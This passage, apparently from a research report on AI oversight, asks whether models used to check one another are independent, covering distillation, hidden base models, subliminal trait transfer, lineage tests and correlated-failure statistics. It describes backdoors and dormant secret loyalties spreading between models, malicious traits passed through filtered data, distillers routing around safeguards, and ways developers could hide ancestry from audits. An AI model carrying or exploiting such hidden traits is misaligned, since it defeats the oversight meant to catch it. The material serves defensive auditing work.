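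The two sides disagree mostly about whether the practice is theft and how much Chinese progress depends on it. The advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. In February, Interconnects doubted that it was crucial even to the later stages of their training, partly because the companies clearly had good reinforcement learning of their own. Neither question matters much for independence. A model distilled with permission is just as closely related to its teacher as one distilled through fake accounts.

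### Whether new defences will keep models apart

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports an equivalent 10- to 100-fold reduction, but only in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anyone who can open an account can still get ordinary answers, and such a count can include only the extraction that Anthropic detects.

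Better defences at one company may also just send distillers to another. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. The other laboratory's model solved the hacking challenges and Claude mostly graded its solutions, so the campaign ended up using models from two American laboratories instead of one.

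The models a developer learns from can also change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A record of which models a developer had learned from could therefore be out of date a day after an auditor signed it. Defences added in October also don't remove what Qwen or Kimi learned from Claude in the summer.

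### Distillation among American developers

Governments that buy AI for their armed forces are unlikely to pair Claude with Qwen and much more likely to pair two American models. The best evidence on whether American developers train on each other's models is Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. On 30 April 2026, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, he admitted that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models (Semafor, *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models*, 2026).

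Musk's admission is more convincing than any of the accusations against Chinese companies, because he made it under oath and had nothing obvious to gain. But "to some extent" could mean anything from a small experiment to a large part of the fine-tuning data for xAI's Grok models. xAI and OpenAI are two of the four developers that signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025. A plan that used Grok to check GPT would rely on two models that are known to be linked, without knowing how closely.

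Other links are harder to establish. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using three open-weight models, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, to help train a new model. Unnamed outside models wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If one of them was Claude or Gemini, the models of two Pentagon suppliers would be linked in a way that neither company has disclosed.

Much of this use is probably minor. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign data processing, in which a developer uses whichever model does it best to clean up or rewrite existing text. A rival's model that reformats a chemistry textbook has less influence on the student model than one that writes all the student's answers about when to refuse an order. A disclosure that said only "we used third-party models" would not distinguish between the two.

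### One company's model under another's name

A model built on another developer's open weights inherits far more than one trained only on that developer's model outputs, because it starts with everything pretraining put into those weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models that it had made by fine-tuning versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Sometimes a model's name identifies both sources, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was built on Meta's Llama weights and trained on the R1 examples.

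Other models have names that don't show which model they were built from. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, and presented it as its own. Within days a user noticed an identifier in the product's traffic that referred to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi, and said that about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model had gone into that base and the rest into Cursor's own training. A co-founder admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake. Moonshot said the use was authorised.

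The distillation accusations are also relevant to this case. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, from which K2.5 descends, on data from GPT-4o. If so, when a customer used an OpenAI model to review code by Composer 2, the two models would be distantly related. Neither product's name mentions Moonshot, the Chinese company that would link them. It is unknown how much of GPT-4o's influence would remain after two further rounds of training.

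Licences only sometimes require companies to disclose which model they built on. Meta's licence for Llama 3 and later versions requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to begin its name with "Llama". The Kimi K2 licence requires a product to display the model's name only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Many Qwen models have a standard software licence that lets a company offer a fine-tuned version as an online service without telling customers it is based on Qwen.

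Customers of one developer may even receive answers from a rival's model. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did the same with selected requests that arrived through coding tools such as Claude Code. Someone who sent a piece of code to Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek for three separate opinions in July 2026 might have received three answers from Claude, which would probably have agreed and given false reassurance.

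If Anthropic is right about this, testing an online service once doesn't establish which model will answer later. Running downloaded weights on one's own computers removes this risk. That is possible with open-weight models like Kimi, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models.

### What distillation passes on

Skill is the most obvious thing a student model gains from its teacher, and it can extend beyond the subjects in the copied text. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or hacking ability even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. It also says the teacher's safeguards don't carry over, which is plausible because a distiller collects useful answers and has little reason to keep refusals. The claim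 about skill is plausible too, but Anthropic has an interest in both conclusions and gives no figures for either.

The student also picks up the teacher's mistakes. If Claude misreads a kind of satellite image and a student trains on thousands of those readings, the student will learn to misread it too. But the effect of training on a teacher's outputs is not always predictable. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs.

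All of this is passed on through what the text says, so someone who read the training data could in principle find it. Subliminal learning is different because it spreads a trait through unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in a paper of that name in July 2025. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

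Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly malicious, and then used it to generate numbers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none.

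The effect almost disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano, but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception and could pass traits to each other. According to OpenAI staff, both had started from the same weights.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the base matters. Its answer to a number puzzle is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 0. One copy, the teacher, is trained to like owls by raising b to 1, which also changes its puzzle answer to 1. A second copy, the student, starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the puzzle, with the teacher's answer of 1 as the target. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student's liking for owls is then 0.5, though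 nothing in its training mentioned owls.

In a model with a different base, the answer to the puzzle might depend on a and some third weight, c. Training on the same answer would raise those two and leave b at 0. Real models have billions of weights and no single one for owls, but the principle is similar. Cloud and colleagues studied a teacher and student with the same starting weights. They proved that if the teacher has moved a small step from those weights, a small step of training on its outputs will generally move the student in the teacher's direction and can't move it in the opposite one. The proof holds whatever the outputs are about, but it doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights.

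### What this means for models with different bases

Frontier developers mostly pretrain their own base models, so the numbers experiment gives some reason to expect that a hidden trait would not pass between models such as Claude and GPT if one trained on harmless-looking text from the other. But many products are built on Qwen, Llama or Kimi, and a trait could still pass this way between two products with the same base.

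Traits that show in the text, even faintly, can pass between models with different bases. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues replaced the lists of numbers with ordinary questions and answers, written by a teacher model that had been told to admire something, such as a particular country. They report that the admiration spread to students from other model families, and that filtering didn't stop it even when the people filtering the data knew how it had been made. Answers in plain language apparently contain hints that are too slight for a filter to catch but consistent enough for any student to learn.

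A secret loyalty that stays dormant until it sees a trigger phrase should be harder to pass on. The earlier teacher's preference for owls was always active, so it could affect everything the teacher wrote, whereas a teacher with a dormant loyalty answers ordinary questions much as a normal model would. Unless the distiller's millions of requests include the trigger, a student with a different base model would see no examples of the disloyal behaviour. This is an inference from how distillation works, and neither paper tested it.

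If the inference is right, distillation across different bases weakens a second model more as a check on ordinary mistakes than as a check on backdoors. Grok could still be a reasonable check on a backdoor in GPT, even if xAI trained it on a good deal of GPT's output. It would be a worse check on GPT's ordinary mistakes, because it would have learned some of them. If the two models shared a base, neither check would be safe, because both models would have any backdoor that was already in the base.

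Buyers can apply any of this only if they know which base each model was built from. Composer 2's customers found out by accident. The shared starting point of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became public only because researchers noticed an odd result and asked about it.

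## Can tests on a finished model reveal its ancestry?

Composer 2's customers learned about its base model from a stray identifier, but an auditor can test for ancestry without such a leak. Anyone who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether one started from the other. This is harder with only the models' answers, and hardest when the models are linked by distillation.

Lineage tests are statistical tests of whether one model descends from another or shares an ancestor with it. Most start from the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated, then calculate a p-value, which is how often unrelated models would look at least as similar as these two do. A p-value of 0.001 means this would happen about once in a thousand tries, so a tiny p-value is strong evidence that the models are related. A large p-value means only that the test found no evidence that they are related.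 Researchers also define "unrelated" differently from one test to the next, so the same result can mean quite different things on different tests.

### Comparing weights

The most reliable test, from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), requires both models' weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that each have their own weights. The test relies on the order of the units within a layer being arbitrary. Swapping two units and rerouting their connections leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Units start with random weights and training works the same way at every position, so every final order is equally likely.

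A tester can get a p-value for the hypothesis that two models had separate random starts without training any new models. The tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, position by position, then shuffles the first model's units at random 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models had separate random starts, the original order is equivalent to another random shuffle, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity of the 100 measurements. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, its units are still in the order they inherited, so the original order gives a higher similarity than every shuffle.

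With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. Combining the results from every layer can give p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. They also clearly detected the ancestry of Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2, even though it had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model that leaked from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

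One test found no sign that Writer's Palmyra-Fin-70B was derived from Llama 2, but that result rules out only one possible parent. An earlier Palmyra model gave almost the same wrong answers as Google's text-unicorn, and explaining why would require the weights of both models.

A developer can hide a model's descent from this version of the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version. In most current language models, each hidden unit combines two signals, each with its own incoming weights. They conjecture that reordering these weights preserves the model's output only if both sets are reordered in the same way. The tester matches the units of the two models twice, once using each signal, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings agree even after shuffling.

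This version also works on models of different shapes. It identified which layers Meta had kept when cutting Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. To simulate an attempt to hide a model's origin, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replaced one of its layers with a wider one trained from scratch to perform the same function. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test linked the altered layer to Llama 2 every time.

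They never replaced all the layers at once, though, and they acknowledge that nobody can list every possible disguise. The disguise-resistant version also lacks the original's mathematical guarantee of an exact p-value, although its output behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

Both versions have the same narrow null hypothesis, that the two models started from separate random weights. This can be true even if the models trained on identical data or one learned entirely from the other's answers. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the first case by training two 7-billion-weight models of the open OLMo design from separate random weights on the same collection of text. They applied four tests at four points, up to 18 billion tokens into training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

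Passing this test would be good evidence against subliminal learning through lists of numbers, which almost always needs the shared starting weights that the test detects. It wouldn't show that two models had avoided training on the same 250 poisoned documents, or that xAI's Grok had learned nothing from OpenAI's models.

The test can't tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. This hardly matters to someone who wants one model to check the other, because the two could share a backdoor in either case.

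### Comparing answers

Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as Claude and GPT, so they have to rely on black-box access, sending a model questions and reading its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses the fact that fine-tuned models tend to continue a text much as their parent would.

A tester sends the same short random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of control models that aren't its ancestors, and records only the next token each model produces. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 70% of prompts and with no control on more than 55%. A standard statistical test then shows whether a gap that large could be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that the suspect resembles the possible parent no more than it resembles the controls, so the test addresses descent only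 indirectly.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on over 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs (its recall), and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were real (its precision).

Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% on the more varied of two benchmarks, but lowered precision from 95% to 92% because the test began to pick up slight similarities between models with no common descent. The choice of control models matters even more. If all the controls are general chatbots, for example, a medical model will appear to descend from any other medical model. With four controls picked at random, precision on the same benchmark fell below 10%.

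Shared training data can also make the test give a false positive. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two small open Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained separately on two versions of one text collection, one with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on about 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77%. The test gave a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, so it would have classified the two models as related.

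A company that relied on this result to enforce a licence would be making a false accusation. The result is still arguably a useful warning to someone who wants two independent checkers, because these two models were trained on nearly the same text.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a method of the same name that looks for inherited mistakes, using multiple-choice questions from a public exam-style benchmark called MMLU. The tester selects 40 of 3,000 questions on which the source model, the possible ancestor, gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered and prefers it by a wide margin. An unrelated model should rarely choose that answer. The suspected descendant then answers each question with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the source's mistakes. Selecting the questions requires the source's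 output probabilities, but scoring the suspect requires only its text answers.

In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as the original on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a later Alibaba model that the researchers count as unrelated, matched the original on 10, the number expected from random guessing.

Across 770 pairs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Nikolić and colleagues' test identified only 19.4%. Much of that gap arose because the comparison often gave the source model a plain prompt and the suspect model a chat-style prompt. When every model got plain prompts, Stemma identified 89.8% and the best rival method 81.6%. Stemma also remained effective when Zhang and colleagues changed the suspect model's instructions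 or let it look up documents, which matters because customers usually use models inside products.

Both methods assume that the developer isn't trying to evade the test. A developer who expected questions from MMLU could train a model to answer them differently, most simply by teaching it the right answers, which would look like ordinary improvement. Private questions would make this harder. Nikolić and colleagues also exclude deliberate disguise from their study, but warn that a developer could hide a model's resemblance to its parent by adding noise to its answers.

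### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues also built a test that can distinguish shared ancestry from shared training data. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the order is random and specific to one training run, even if a rival trains on the same documents. If a suspect model predicts passages better the later they appeared in a developer's training run, it almost certainly derives from that run.

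The tester needs a sample of the source model's training passages and their positions in the training order. The tester uses the suspect model's output probabilities to measure how predictable each passage is, then subtracts the same measure for an unrelated model to adjust for some passages being easier to predict than others. The test is whether the adjusted predictability correlates with position. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of that training run, and the p-value is exact regardless of what the data contained. This test gives the correct result for the two Pythia models that the other test misclassified.

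Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs very many passages. For a model behind a commercial interface, they estimated that the test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The test can also work when the interface returns only text, because the tester can check how often the suspect model's next token matches the one in the passage.

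The test also revealed what is almost certainly an error in the documentation of a model that researchers had been using for years. EleutherAI lists the training data for this Pythia model as the collection without duplicates. The model showed no trace of that collection's order but a very strong trace of the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Three of the Pythia descendants largely escaped detection, and all three had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that removing the trace damages the model. But these were ordinary fine-tuned models whose makers had no reason to hide anything, and someone who set out to remove the trace might find a way that does less damage.

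The test can also miss a shared base model. If two companies fine-tune the same open-weight model, neither company's own training order affects the other's model. Detecting the link would require the base model's training order, and that model's developer may not be involved in the audit.

A variant of the test needs only text from the suspect model, so the tester doesn't have to query it. The source model's developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the typical p-value was about 0.001. This might help expose a product that passes its customers' questions to a rival's model without telling them, as Anthropic says Moonshot's did.

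### Detecting distillation

A student model trained by distillation has its own starting weights and training order, so detecting distillation takes different evidence. Measuring how well a suspected student predicts each possible teacher's writing works badly, because some teachers' writing is easier for any model to predict.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model suspected of being distilled from another with an earlier version of itself. If DeepSeek's answers are much easier for the new version to predict than for the old one, and GPT's only slightly easier, DeepSeek is the likelier teacher. Each answer's score is the new version's average log-probability per token minus the old version's. The possible teacher with the highest average score is the best match.

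Tests can reliably identify the teacher a model was distilled from when the tester knows that the teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 small students from three teachers, and their method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models that other people had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, the method could identify the teacher after a student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers.

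An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model had a teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues decide this by checking whether the gap between the top two candidates' scores exceeds a threshold, which they set using models with known histories. They tested the threshold on 76 cases, half with the true teacher among the candidates and half without, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. Accuracy was 82.9% for students that weren't used to set the threshold, but only 60.5% for teachers that weren't. An auditor checking whether Grok had learned from GPT would be in the latter situation, with a teacher not used to set the threshold, unless other known students of GPT were available to set it.

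The method also fails when only a model's final answers are available, which is the situation that matters most for commercial models. When Rawat and colleagues left out DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the method didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Developers who hide their models' reasoning to prevent distillation therefore also make distillation harder for outsiders to prove.

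A developer can also avoid detection without meaning to. The method found the right teacher for only half of the students that had learned from answers written in an unusual format. Showing the possible teachers examples of the student's style raised this to three in four. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model the method would identify as the teacher if one model wrote the training text and another rewrote it. They also tested only students with a single teacher, while companies such as Moonshot allegedly used several.

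Rawat and colleagues tried the method on some well-known models. The results suggest that Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from DeepSeek-R1, which fits the release dates. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top of the possible teachers. DeepSeek-R1 also showed familiarity with the unusual typographic characters that o1 often uses, a second sign of o1's influence. These findings support OpenAI's accusation without relying on its account records, but the evidence is weak. Three of Google's Gemma models that probably never learned from o1 showed a faint familiarity with the same characters, and one of the study's authors works at OpenAI. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, the only earlier version available was GPT-2 from 2019, and the researchers regard the gpt-oss result as highly uncertain.

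In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) address the narrower problem of determining whether a particular question was in a developer's distillation data. A distilled model tends to assign higher probabilities to the words of its answer when it trained on the question. Their method therefore measures how far the lower probabilities among the answer's first 300 tokens fall below near-certainty. On a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that they distilled themselves, it identified 47% of the questions used in distillation and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

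The test is too unreliable to show much about a single question, but an accuser may have thousands. Anthropic presumably has records of the questions that distillers sent to Claude. If the same error rates held, the test would flag about 470 of 1,000 questions that Kimi had trained on, and about 10 of 1,000 it had never seen. Because Kimi's weights are public, anyone with the list of questions could run the test. The result wouldn't show where the answers came from, though, since Moonshot could have put the same questions to another model.

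### What a passed test is worth

Most of these researchers had licence enforcement in mind, where the worst mistake is a false accusation. An exact p-value limits how often false accusations happen, but not how often a test misses a real relationship, which is the mistake that should worry someone choosing models to act as checks on each other.

Suppose that 20% of the model pairs an auditor tests are related, and that the test flags 85% of related pairs and wrongly flags 3% of unrelated ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, 200 are related, and the test misses 30 of them. Of the 800 unrelated pairs, 776 pass. So 30 of the 806 pairs that pass are related, and a pass lowers the chance that a pair is related from 20% to about 3.7%.

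Passing the test makes a pair of models less likely to be related, but doesn't guarantee that they are unrelated. A scheme in which three models must all approve involves three pairs, and even if every pair passes, there is still roughly an 11% chance that at least one pair is related. That figure depends on the share of pairs assumed to be related before testing, which nobody knows for frontier models. If half of all pairs were related, a pair that passed would still have a 13% chance of being related.

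Evasion changes the result much more. If developers can hide their models' descent well enough to cut the catch rate from 85% to 20%, the test misses 160 of the 200 related pairs, and a pass lowers the chance of kinship only from 20% to 17%. A pass would look the same to the auditor at either catch rate. Among these studies, only Zhu and colleagues' experiment with replaced layers measured a catch rate against developers actively trying to avoid detection.

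Adding a second test helps if it misses different pairs. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would cut the remaining chance from 3.7% to about 0.6%. But two tests that compare answers will probably miss the same heavily altered descendants, so an auditor would gain more by combining a test of answers with one of weights or training order.

"Related" in this example also covers only relationships that the test can detect. If the 20% were pairs linked by distillation, passing the weights test would leave the chance that a pair is related at about 20%.

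### Frontier models and closed developers

Researchers have mostly tried these tests on models far smaller than frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, and the leading American companies don't publish their models' sizes. For each study, the table lists the largest suspect model whose ancestry the researchers knew, so they could check the test's result.

| Test | Largest suspect with known ancestry | What closed developers would have to open |
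|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion weights | Both models' weights, or matching internal signals |
| Next-token agreement | 4 billion | Nothing beyond ordinary queries |
| Stemma | 14 billion | One model's output probabilities |
| Training order | 12 billion | The order of some of one model's training data |
| Reference-based distillation detection | 70 billion | The suspect's output probabilities, an earlier version of it, and the possible teacher's full reasoning |
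| Distillation-data detection | 32 billion | The suspect's output probabilities |

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows the right answer, so the result is little evidence of the method's accuracy at that size.

It is hard to predict how the other tests would do on larger models. The mathematics behind the original weights test doesn't depend on model size. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that larger models retain more of their training order, which should help their test. Inferring ancestry from models' answers could get harder, because larger, more accurate models make more similar errors. Frontier models also get much more fine-tuning than most of the models in these studies, which could make a shared base model harder to detect.

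The existing tests would work quite well on a case like Cursor's Composer 2. Anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi to get its output probabilities, choose 40 questions that it gets wrong in distinctive ways, and ask Composer 2 the same questions. Comparing Claude with GPT is much harder, because an outsider has neither model's weights.

For that pair, the two companies could let an auditor load both sets of weights on one secure machine. They might not even have to give the auditor the weights, because the disguise-resistant test uses the signals inside each model as it reads a set of texts. Each company could run the same texts and hand over the signals from a few layers. The auditor would then need to confirm that the signals came from the model each company sells.

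Training order may be the easiest thing for a developer to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only part of it, such as the order in which the model trained on Wikipedia articles. Rivals would learn little from this, since everyone already assumes that frontier models train on Wikipedia. A dishonest developer could submit a made-up order, which would make any rival's model look unrelated. But the auditor can catch this by first running the test on the developer's own model, which should show a clear trace of the order if it is real.

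Testing for distillation would require the most disclosure, and both developers would have to provide it. To find out whether Grok had learned from GPT, an auditor would need Grok's output probabilities and a version of Grok from before the suspected distillation. The auditor would also need GPT's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides to stop rivals from training on it.

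## How is joint failure between models measured?

To find out how often two models are wrong on the same case, a tester has to run both on many cases with known answers and count the shared errors. Even a perfect ancestry test wouldn't show this. Much of the mathematics for interpreting the error counts dates from the 1980s, when researchers asked whether separately written programs fail independently.

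### Why separately built systems fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) considers all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programs that would fail on it.

Suppose someone picks two of the programs at random and gives both an input of difficulty 0.3. Each fails with probability 0.3, so both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For any one known input, the failures are independent. When the input is also random, they aren't, because one program's failure is a sign that the input is probably hard, which makes the other's failure more likely. Averaging over all inputs gives:

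P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be the square of the average difficulty. For a randomly chosen pair, the probability exceeds that square by the variance of difficulty across inputs. Variance is never negative, so the pair fails together at least as often as independent programs would, and equally often only if every input is equally difficult. Independence therefore depends on how much difficulty varies, and a low failure rate is not evidence of it.

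Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to systems that find different inputs hard. If a and b are the chances that each system fails on a given input, then:

P(both fail) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when inputs that are harder than average for one system are mostly harder than average for the other too. The same formula works for two language models. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a is the chance that the first model errs on a particular case in a fresh run. The formula holds only if the models work on the case separately, with neither seeing the other's verdict first.

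Shared difficulty makes the covariance positive. If, for any two cases, the same one is harder for both models, then both have a higher chance of error on that case. The difference in error chance between the two cases therefore has the same sign for each model, and the product of the two differences can't be negative. The average of that product over all pairs of cases is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either.

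In the earlier example of two unrelated models, each model's error chance is 0.1 on the hard tenth of cases and 0 on the rest, which gives an average error chance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.0009. If their errors were independent, both models would err on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases. Adding the covariance gives the actual rate of 0.001, which is ten times higher.

The gap can be much larger. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail, while the rest have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A random program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a random pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if failures were independent. When nearly all errors occur on a few hard inputs, a second program adds little protection.

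### Whether different methods can do better

Covariance can also be negative, as it is for the earlier pair of models, where one errs only on night-time images and the other only on daytime ones. It can be negative even when both models err at both times. Suppose half the images are from daytime and half from night. One model misreads 1.5% of night images and 0.5% of daytime images, and the other does the reverse. Each errs on 1% of images overall, so independence would predict joint errors on 100 images per million. If their errors are independent within day and within night, they err together on 0.015 × 0.005 of the images, or 75 per million.

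To get such pairs, Littlewood and Miller proposed forcing the development teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. A negative covariance has been hard to find in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation in difficulty for two experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs and negative for a second set, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

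Using different methods can help even if the covariance is positive, as long as it is smaller than it would be for two systems built the same way. If two methods produce equally reliable programs on average, a pair with one program from each method should fail together less often than a pair from a single method typically does. But if one method is much less reliable, its programs may fail so often on the inputs where the other method's programs fail that two programs built by the more reliable method would be safer.

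These results are all averages over the programs that teams might have written, but a buyer needs to know about particular systems. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the dependence between two systems' failures has to be measured rather than assumed. AI models are easier to measure than 1980s software in one respect, because testers can easily run a model on thousands of extra cases, but they still have to choose a statistic.

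### Statistics for two models

The simplest is **agreement when both are wrong**, which Kim and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions:

agreement when both are wrong = cases where both give the same wrong answer ÷ cases where both are wrong

Two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree 1/3 of the time on the four-option questions described earlier, and 12.7% of the time on Kim and colleagues' other set, whose questions had up to ten options. High agreement can point to a shared origin, as it did for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. But the statistic doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. A pair that errs together once in 10,000 cases, always with the same answer, scores 100%, while a far more dangerous pair that errs together in one case out of five, but gives the same wrong answer only half the time, scores 50%. The statistic is useless for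 decisions to approve or refuse, because there is only one wrong answer and every pair scores 100%.

**Pairwise error correlation** does take account of how often both err. It is the covariance of the two models' errors, rescaled so that identical errors give 1 and unrelated errors give 0. If the models err at rates p and q, and err together at rate j, then:

r = (j − pq) ÷ √(p(1−p) × q(1−q))

When errors are rare, a small correlation can hide a large effect. If two models each err on 1% of cases and err together ten times as often as independent models would, their correlation is only 0.09. Correlation also understates the link between models of unequal accuracy. Suppose one model errs on 1% of cases and another on 10%, including every case the first gets wrong. The weaker model would never catch the better one's mistakes, yet the correlation would be only 0.30.

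Ghanem proposes a more direct figure, the coincident-failure ratio, which is the joint failure rate divided by the rate expected under independence, or j ÷ pq. It is 1 for independent models, 10 for the pair with a correlation of 0.09, and below 1 for pairs that fail together less often than independent models would. If one model writes code and another checks it, a tester can estimate the ratio by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. The ratio means little without the models' error rates, which limit how high it can go. It can reach 100 for two models that each err on 1% of cases, but only 2 for two that each err on half.

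**CAPA**, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It measures how much more two models agree than their accuracy would lead one to expect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer, adds up the products for each question and averages the sums over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies as these two. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of p and q, and each question has n options, chance agreement is pq + (1−p)(1−q) ÷ (n−1). For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, this is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If their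 observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. CAPA can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Unlike error consistency, an older measure, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. It also uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. This helps when, on a question with two options, one model gives an answer 51% and another gives it 49%, because their top answers differ but their probabilities are almost identical. Developers often don't reveal these probabilities, but a tester can instead assign a probability of 1 to each model's chosen answer.

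For security, CAPA's main weakness is that it mixes agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, so it doesn't give the joint failure rate. It also assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, although one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that neither CAPA's chance baseline nor Kim and colleagues' allows for some questions being harder than others. How much agreement counts as excessive therefore depends on the null model, the tester's chosen description of independent models.

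### Statistics for a larger group

The **effective number of models** converts a group's correlations into a number of independent models:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k−1)r)

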